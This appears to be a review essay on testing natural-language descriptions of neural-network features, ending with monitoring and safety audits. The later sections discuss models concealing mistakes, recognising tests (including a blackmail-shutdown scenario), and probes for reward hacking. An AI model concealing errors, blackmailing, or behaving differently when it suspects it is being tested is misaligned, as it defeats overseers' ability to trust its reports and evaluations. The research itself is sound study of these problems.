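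Generating examples from the description, as Huang and colleagues did, is more effective. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this automatically for networks that classify images. They propose descriptions based on the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron, use an image generator to make new pictures from each description, and measure how often these activate the neuron. One neuron's top pictures suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The new beard pictures activated it 26% of the time, and the new coat pictures 98%. Across one layer of the network ResNet-50, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. This comparison favors the new method, because it sets aside neurons without a clear preference and removes descriptions that fail this same check. The check also can't reveal what else activates the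 neuron, since it only tests pictures generated from the description.

Strongly activating examples can also hide what prevents a neuron from activating. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a small network modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly. One output responds to rightward movement only if nothing is moving left. All its strongest examples show rightward movement, so anyone describing it from those would probably write "rightward movement" and wrongly predict a response when things move both ways. They recommend looking at the inputs that lower a neuron's activation the most. They found that networks trained on ordinary photographs also use what is absent from an image, especially to distinguish similar classes such as dog breeds.

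Researchers have also become better at checking whether a test's results depend on the description. Chen compared simple rules that ignored the descriptions with models that read them.

| Test | Model that reads the description | Rule that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features on Neuronpedia (balanced accuracy) | 0.838 | 0.979 |
| Simulation by GPT-4, 400 neurons from OpenAI's release (correlation) | 0.160 | 0.227 |
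| Simulation by a newer model on ordinary web text, 49 features (correlation) | 0.331 | 0.015 |

The fuzzing test marks some of the tokens in a passage. Neuronpedia had cropped more than 90% of the activating passages to put the strongest activation on the middle token, so a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked easily beat the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well. In OpenAI's data, each neuron's five most activating passages came first, so a rule could score well by predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else.

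These results show that a score of 0.838 is unimpressive, because a rule that ignores the text can get a nearly perfect score on the same test. They don't show that the language models used such a shortcut. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, and Chen found no sign that the models in the fuzzing test relied on the middle token, although only 16 items per model could have revealed it.

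For the last row of the table, Chen cut passages from web text at random points, so position was no longer a clue. The model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions of other features. The right descriptions therefore helped it predict activations, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

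Besides swapping the descriptions, another control is to run the same procedure on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper named after this study, recommends that researchers repeat their analyses on randomised networks.

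In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model with random weights, trained autoencoders on both the original and random versions, and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was smaller for larger models.

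The features explain much of this. A network with random weights still gives every token its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers can transform these lists without completely mixing them up. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to a single token. In the random versions of the largest model, one feature responded to "papers", another to "trainers" and a third to "small". Such features are easy to describe and predict. When Heap and colleagues gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared, scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

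The trained networks also had features for single tokens, especially in early layers. But in later layers their features responded to a wider variety of tokens, which didn't happen in the random networks. Some of these features still scored well. The average score didn't reflect this difference, because predicting a feature for "papers" counted as much as predicting a feature for something more abstract.

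In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks but made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt vector. In one version, the decoder's directions started random and could move only a limited distance during training. This autoencoder's features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder's. It also did about as well on a test of editing facts by changing features' activations, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

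This seems to suggest that autoencoders can produce interpretable features without learning anything. But the restriction was looser than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a learned part of length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

at right angles to the starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the one in this experiment, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular meaningful direction. A learned part of 0.6 is about 30 times as large, so these decoders could have learned a good deal. Their encoders, which determine the activations that a description has to predict, had no such restriction.

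The version with a random, frozen encoder is therefore a better test here. Its training could adjust only the level at which each feature became active and the direction it then added. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. So a learned encoder seems to matter for interpretability, although a random one still produced some features with convincing descriptions.

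Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. A researcher could describe every feature in such an autoencoder correctly and still know nothing about most of the features that produced the data. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

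### True descriptions of things nobody learned

Heap and colleagues mention a reply to their own result. A random network does carry out a simple computation, since it preserves some of the structure of its input, and the autoencoder's features may accurately reflect this. If a feature responds to "papers" and nothing else, then "papers" is a true description of it and deserves its high score.

The reply seems right but incomplete. If a librarian shelved every book at random, a catalogue of the books' locations could still be perfectly accurate and help people find books. But it would reveal nothing about how the librarian organises knowledge, because the librarian hasn't organised anything. The catalogue would mislead only someone who took its accuracy as evidence of a system.

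Likewise, a good score can be evidence that a description fits a feature without being evidence that the network learned the concept described. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what a method measures and what researchers conclude as a separate failure. A good score is evidence of learning only to the extent that good scores are more common in trained networks than in random ones.

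The description "films" is much harder to explain away than "papers". *Casablanca*, *Jaws* and *Titanic* have no word in common, and we would not expect a network with random weights to treat them alike. If one feature responds to all three, and to other film titles that weren't used to write its description, the network has probably learned something about films. The evidence is stronger if the feature doesn't respond to "Casablanca" where it means the city, because the word is the same. Researchers could also examine copies of the network saved during training to see when the feature began to distinguish the film from the city.

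A feature for a single word may still matter in a trained network. The response to "papers" may have existed before training, but later layers could have learned to use it, for example to predict that the next words will be about a university or a court. Testing this would take an intervention, as with OpenAI's full-stop neuron.

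## Whether predictive descriptions support interventions

People who understand a machine can usually predict what will happen if they change part of it. Suppose a model keeps bringing up films in conversations about cooking, and an engineer considers turning down the film-title feature. The engineer can predict from the description "film titles" when the feature will be active, but not how the model will behave once the feature is weaker.

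### Three kinds of question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about neural networks using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three kinds of question:

1. Association: when is the film-title feature active?
2. Intervention: how do the model's replies change, on average, if researchers switch the feature off?
3. Counterfactual: the model has just recommended *Casablanca* to one particular user. Would it have done so if the feature had been inactive?

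A simulation score measures only association. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict a feature's activations on new text even if no one has confirmed the feature's causal role. For example, activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may produce both. If the film-title feature is only correlated with the model's talk about films in this way, turning it down won't stop the model from talking about them.

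The average effect of an intervention doesn't show what it did in a single case. Suppose 60 of 100 replies mention a film, and only 40 do when researchers switch a feature off. Switching it off might have removed the film from 20 replies and changed nothing else. It might also have removed the film from 50 replies and added one to 30 others. In the first case, the chance that a given mention depended on the feature is 20/60, or one in three, and in the second it is 50/60, or five in six.

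Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same conversation with the same random choices and change only the one activation, which they couldn't do with a patient. They can then see what this particular change would have done. But "if the feature had been inactive" could also mean that the user had never mentioned a film, in which case many other features would have been different too. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed.

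Researchers' wording often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable experiments.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues, whose audit found many errors in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, also tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' effects. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts of the form "The year after … is". To test a neuron described as "years", for example, they would record its activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year and the model uses it to answer, the model should output 2001. If the model still outputs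 2024, the neuron doesn't play that role in this task.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures the share of input pairs for which the model gives the answer the swap should produce. The model must solve the task perfectly without any swap, so that wrong answers after a swap don't simply reflect an inability to do the task.

Huang and colleagues chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, times and locations) that together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions. They tested these concepts on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. Because a network may spread a concept over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, starting with those that GPT-4's descriptions most confidently linked to the concept. As baselines, they used randomly selected neurons and the neurons that were most active on the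 relevant words in the test inputs and least active on other words.

Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Those selected for numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by their actual activations. Using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit was therefore little better than choosing at random. They also found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

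Knowing when neurons are active can still help with interventions. The more successful baseline used only that information, and in the first layer the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Part of the problem was that GPT-4's descriptions were inaccurate, so better ones might have picked out better neurons. But the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and an engineer could not have learned from an accurate description of one of them that changing it alone would do almost nothing.

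A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the neuron might matter for a task that nobody tried. A neuron that detects numbers in the first layer may serve a different function from one that compares numbers in a later layer, even if both have the description "numerical values".

Bills and colleagues regarded ablation scoring as their gold standard. It intervenes on the network, but it tests only whether the simulator's predictions are close enough to the real activations to replace them. A description could therefore get a perfect score without mentioning any effect of the neuron.

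### Describing what a feature does

Researchers can also describe a feature by its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it turned the model's output towards war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". An engineer who knew only the description "business competition" might amplify the feature to make a model write about markets and get text about war instead.

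The team compared the two kinds of description on 12,160 features from four language models. The input-based descriptions came, as usual, from the texts that activated each feature most. For the output-based descriptions, a language model summarised a list of tokens. One method listed the tokens that the feature's direction would promote most directly, and another amplified the feature and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

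The researchers then tested every description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the network continued a few open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model read the description and all three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

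Input-based and output-based descriptions each did better on their own test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Some of the input-based descriptions came from another team, which had used simulation scores to choose the best of several candidates. These descriptions did best on the input test, but output-based descriptions of the same features still beat them on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Paulo and colleagues in which several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. Choosing descriptions by how well they predict activations may therefore not make them any better at describing a feature's effects.

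Combining the two kinds generally worked best. For Gemma-2 features, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. But the judge still often failed to match a description to the feature's effects. On the output test, where chance is 33%, the best results were about 66% for features of the vector that passes from layer to layer and 45% to 50% for features inside the layers. The test is also fairly easy, because two random features will often produce texts on different subjects. It shows that a description gives some idea of a feature's effect, but not that an engineer could use the description to get a precise result.

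What activates a feature is often similar to what the feature promotes. The team compared the input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, and for 23 the output-based one was a more general version of the other. For another 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, like business and war, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear connection. An engineer who assumes that a feature promotes whatever activates it will often be right, but can't tell from the input-based description alone when that assumption fails.

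Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a sharper split between the tokens that most activate a feature and the tokens it makes the model produce. One feature in an early layer responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair, although its most activating tokens weren't words for hair. Across thousands of features in two Gemma models, hardly any scored highly on both input and output measures. When they discarded features with weak effects on the output, steering worked two to three times as well on a standard benchmark.

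A feature that scores low on both measures might still do something important. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that can change a model's attention, meaning which earlier tokens it draws information from, without corresponding to any recognisable word at their input or output.

Descriptions of what activates a feature directly support one kind of intervention, changing the text. If a feature responds to film titles, an engineer can stop it from activating by deleting them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on systems that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a document. For each feature that contributed to the verdict, a language model read the feature's description and rewrote documents to remove only what the description mentioned. The resulting changes in the verdict correlated with the features' estimated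 importance at 0.69 to 0.81 on one collection of documents and 0.36 to 0.62 on another. The descriptions were therefore good enough to guide the edits, but they didn't have to include the features' effects, because the researchers had estimated those separately.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to turn an activation vector into text and back, which gives researchers another way to intervene: they can edit the text instead of choosing a feature to amplify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model began that line, already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

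To test this, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into vectors, and the researchers took the difference $\Delta$ between them. They then added a scaled copy of this difference to the model's own activation vector $h$ at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

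Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the length of $h$. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The method uses only the difference between two explanations, so it doesn't require the whole explanation to be true. The false line about a white jacket appeared in both versions, so its contribution to the vector should have largely cancelled out. The result therefore supports the claim about the rhyme but doesn't test the rest of the explanation.

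Even that support is limited, because adding a vector built from text about mice might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second experiment that partly avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and steered with the difference between the vectors built from the original and edited text. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. Since the edit inserted no number for the model to repeat, this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't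 reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The location of the change also matters. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. An explanation can describe a plan correctly without identifying which layer an engineer should change.

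### Features that the network may not use

Some features may have no effect on the network's behaviour. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe patterns in a network's internal state, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. Methods such as sparse autoencoders look for patterns in the activations of one layer, so they may find features of the first kind and miss those of the second.

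One of the essay's examples is a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use the colour and the shape separately, so "red" and "circle" are features of the model. But a sparse autoencoder learns to use as few active features as possible. It can represent a red circle with two features, "red" and "circle", or with a single feature for red circles, so it will learn a separate feature for each of the four combinations. The description "red circles" would perfectly predict when one of these features is active, but no later layer uses red circles as a separate category.

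An engineer could still work with these features, though the descriptions are awkward. They could make the network treat a red circle as blue by switching off "red circles" and switching on "blue circles". Someone who studied how the later layers responded might also discover that colour and shape were separate.

Another example is worse for the engineer. A small network uses ten neurons to compute an approximation of $x^2$. It gets its output by multiplying the list of ten activations, $a$, by a fixed list of weights, $w$. If researchers change the activations by some amount $v$ at right angles to $w$, then

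$$w \cdot (a + v) = w \cdot a + w \cdot v = w \cdot a$$

and the output stays exactly the same. Nine of the ten independent directions in this space have no effect at all. A feature along one of them could still be easy to predict, for example by being large whenever $x$ is above 3. Its description would be accurate, and steering with it would do nothing.

The essay shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. Heap and colleagues' random networks are an extreme case, because an untrained network hasn't learned to use its features. Arad and colleagues successfully steered trained networks with sparse autoencoder features, so at least some of those features affect the output. The essay suggests using information from several layers or from the network's weights to find features, so that the search accounts for how the network uses its activations.

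### When interventions mislead

Interventions can reveal whether a feature has an effect, but researchers can misread the results, partly because an intervention may put the network into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. They found unnatural states after several common kinds of intervention. Even copying values from real inputs can produce such a state, because two values can each be normal without ever occurring together.

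This is harmless if the unnatural part lies in a direction that later layers ignore, but it can also make a wrong hypothesis look right. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It chooses A whenever the units' activations add up to more than zero. To find out what distinguishes the classes, a researcher takes the average difference between the network's internal states for A and B and adds it to the states for B.

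| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention seems to succeed, because the network now puts both B cases in class A. In the first case, however, it does so entirely through unit 3, which is never active on a normal input, so the experiment doesn't show how the network usually recognises that kind of A. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same kind of illusion, in which an intervention changes a model's behaviour as intended, but through a normally dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising unnatural states when searching for the directions to change,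 but they don't yet have a general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

The strength of an intervention can also change its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. When asked about itself, the model gave such a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. The label "AI disclaimers" fit the feature's normal activity and implied that strengthening it would make disclaimers more common, but at the highest strength they disappeared. At half that strength, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. In another model, a similar change replaced the disclaimers with a coherent voice that spoke as "we".

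A feature may also seem unimportant when tested alone, because other features can compensate for its loss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, some replies were still grammatical but had meaningless placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. A strict test found such placeholders in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers made equally large changes in random directions.

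Conversely, a group of neurons need not be the mechanism behind an answer just because changing the group changes the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) followed up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle based on *The Lion King*. Removing 18 random neurons didn't. Yavuz reproduced this kind of effect in three smaller models with the question of who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and did the same for other two-step questions.

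The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. The full group switched the model's preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of them, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to switch it. Calling either subset "the neurons that identify the villain" would be wrong if it implied that the model needed them.

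A model may need neurons that don't carry the information their description mentions. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made hardly any difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, not on information about a particular city. A comparison with random neurons alone would have made "capital cities" seem like a well-tested description.

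### What a description needs to include

To guide an intervention, a description has to include what activates the feature, what effect the feature has, and the conditions under which that effect was observed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the effects of steering can vary between prompts and sometimes go against the intended direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering can improve the targeted behaviour while damaging unrelated abilities, and tries to predict which features will have these side effects before they are steered.

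A useful description of the film-title feature might read as follows. The feature is active on film titles in ordinary prose. Increasing its activation, up to twice the usual maximum, makes the model more likely to discuss actors and plots, mainly in conversation and hardly at all in code. Increasing it further makes the text repetitive. Switching the feature off has little effect unless a second feature, for directors' names, is also off. An engineer with this description would know that turning down the film-title feature alone probably won't keep films out of conversations about cooking, and that the next step is to try turning down both features.

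The engineer would still have to rerun the particular conversation with both features off, but they would have a definite prediction to test, which "film titles" alone doesn't provide.

A simulation score gives researchers no reason to write such a description. Only the first sentence about the feature helps a simulator predict its activations. The rest would leave the score unchanged, or lower it if the mention of actors and directors misled the simulator. Researchers who want descriptions that support interventions therefore have to test whether a reader can use them to predict what an intervention will do.

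## Whether predictive descriptions can support safety judgments

Suppose a company is about to release a language model, and one of the model's features has the description "keeping secrets". The company's safety team could read transcripts in which the feature is active, looking for signs that the model hides things from its users. It could set up an alarm that goes off whenever the feature becomes active after release. Or it could declare the model safe in this respect because the feature stayed inactive throughout testing. The same description, with the same simulation score, might be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read but far too weak to justify declaring the model safe.

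### What each use requires

In an investigation, a description only has to be right often enough to be worth following up. If one description in five is right and each takes an hour to check, the team spends about five hours per discovery, which is worthwhile if the discovery reveals a serious fault. The team checks every description by other means before acting on it, so a false one mostly wastes time.

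Monitoring requires the feature to be active in most of the dangerous cases and inactive in nearly all the others. The second condition is hard to meet because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose the model hides something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 100 million conversations, it will catch 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The monitor might still be useful, because reviewing 100,000 conversations is much easier than reviewing 100 million.

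A monitor can raise an alarm without a description in words. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect when a model exploits flaws in the way a task is scored. Descriptions become important when someone has to decide what an alarm means or what kinds of misbehaviour the monitor is likely to miss.

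Declaring a model safe means claiming that it doesn't do certain things. An inactive "keeping secrets" feature shows that the model isn't hiding anything only if the feature is active whenever the model hides something, no other part of the network could do the same job, and both remain true in untested situations. An accurate description of when the feature is active on ordinary text doesn't establish any of these conditions.

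### What a clean record shows

The team might hope to make up for these gaps by running many tests. Suppose that it runs 10,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

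A failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would have produced at least one failure in 10,000 tests more than 95% of the time. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number may be much smaller, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the team would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the team wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The bound would then be about 3%, or three million failures.

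Above all, the bound applies only if the model's real use resembles the tests. Suppose the model always fails in an unusual situation that occurs in one in 10,000 real conversations. If the people writing the tests didn't think of that situation, their tests won't reveal the problem, however many they write. Even 10,000 tests drawn at random from real conversations would have a 37% chance of missing it.

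Interpretability seems to offer a way around this problem, because researchers who could see the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour wouldn't have to wait for the behaviour to occur. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour because they can't see how their models work. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would probably detect a model's tendency to deceive or seek power.

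A description supported only by a simulation score gives no assurance about unfamiliar kinds of text. If a simulator makes no serious errors on 10,000 texts, we can put a bound on how often it makes them, but only for similar texts. Researchers who knew how the network computes the feature could work out how it should respond to a kind of text they had never tried.

### Ordinary text and unusual cases

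A feature might be described as "keeping secrets" because, in a sample of ordinary text, it activates on passages about surprise parties, spies and family scandals. After release, the model might carry out tasks as an agent on a company's computers. Suppose it deletes an important file by mistake and leaves this out of its report. Will the feature be active?

The description doesn't settle this, because the feature might respond to stories about secrets, to any text whose writer knows something the reader doesn't, or just to phrases such as "don't tell". On ordinary text, these three rules would predict nearly the same activations, so a simulation score could hardly distinguish them. Their predictions differ on the agent's report, which doesn't mention secrecy. The most dangerous cases may often be like this, because someone hiding something has a reason not to talk about hiding it.

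A feature's effect may also change if an unfamiliar input activates it far more strongly than anything in the sample did. In the experiments with the "AI disclaimers" feature, a much stronger activation had a quite different effect from a moderate one.

The team could test the description on the cases that matter by writing transcripts in which an agent conceals a mistake, and others in which it makes the same mistake but admits it. These would be much more informative than another 10,000 web pages. The test would still miss cases the team failed to imagine, and a staged case may not affect the model as a real one would.

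### The cost of being wrong

Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that how much of this evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the researchers were wrong. Philosophers of science call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". They argue that researchers should require more evidence before accepting a hypothesis if an error would harm people.

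A simple decision rule shows why. Let $G$ be the gain from releasing a model that really is safe and $L$ the loss from releasing one that isn't. Releasing the model is worthwhile on average only if

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} < \frac{G}{L}$$

If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the odds that the model is unsafe have to be below 1 in 1,000. For an investigation, where a mistake wastes an hour, much worse odds are acceptable.

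Sullivan returns to the networks that classify moles and sexual orientation from photographs, and argues that researchers need more evidence before they accept that the sexual orientation network explains anything. The idea that faces reveal the origins of sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics.

When the stakes are higher, researchers need more independent evidence that the pattern they found holds in the world. They also need more transparency, to confirm that the network uses this pattern. Transparency mattered in the sexual-orientation case, because researchers discovered the network's reliance on grooming by highlighting the parts of the photographs that influenced it most. Sullivan adds that when the stakes are high, researchers should use a more reliable method of interpretation even if it needs more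 computing power.

For the "keeping secrets" feature, meeting the first demand requires tests on texts that resemble the dangerous cases, and meeting the second requires interventions that show whether the model uses the feature when it hides something.

For situations unlike any they have tested, researchers can't calculate the probability that the description is right. They have to decide which evidence to rely on, and that decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If they could calculate the probability, it would be reasonable for them to report it and let the company weigh the consequences.

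Sullivan addresses when a model can explain something, and explicitly leaves aside when people should deploy one. Sullivan also allows that transparency might matter less in some high-stakes uses. This could be true of a monitor with a long record, if people regularly check what it flags and a sample of what it doesn't. It is much less plausible for a declaration of safety, because the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has seen yet.

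### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that imperfect descriptions can be useful in an investigation. The auditors used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose explanations of activation vectors often contain false details. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which it answered in Russian. The explanations linked the user with Russian even before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

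The team then looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations named the right language well before the model began to answer and rarely named any other foreign language, so the NLA probably wasn't generating language names at random.

The pattern suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The team later found training data that matched this description. Although only retraining the model without the data would show directly that the data caused the problem, the explanations had led to a specific, correct prediction.

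In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. To check this, the team used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while the model read the problem, outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result.

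Deception also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team thought the model had registered the mismatch without planning to mislead anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish whether the model planned to mislead, which would matter more to a safety team.

### Signs that the model recognised a test

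The auditors also used NLAs to find out whether the model could tell it was being tested. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether the NLA explanation for any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such explanation. In seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. It found such signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

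A result of 5% is less impressive than it sounds, because each transcript had 50 chances to produce a false alarm. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts flagged would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed when it should. They steered the model with a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something about how the model represents its situation, but they don't show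 that a score of 26% means the model recognised 26% of the tests.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model more often wrote that it suspected a test than the NLA indicated such a suspicion. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model wrote this, but even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

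If a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested, the 10,000 tests differ from real use in the way that matters most, and the bound of 3 in 10,000 calculated from them doesn't apply after release.

### What an audit that finds nothing shows

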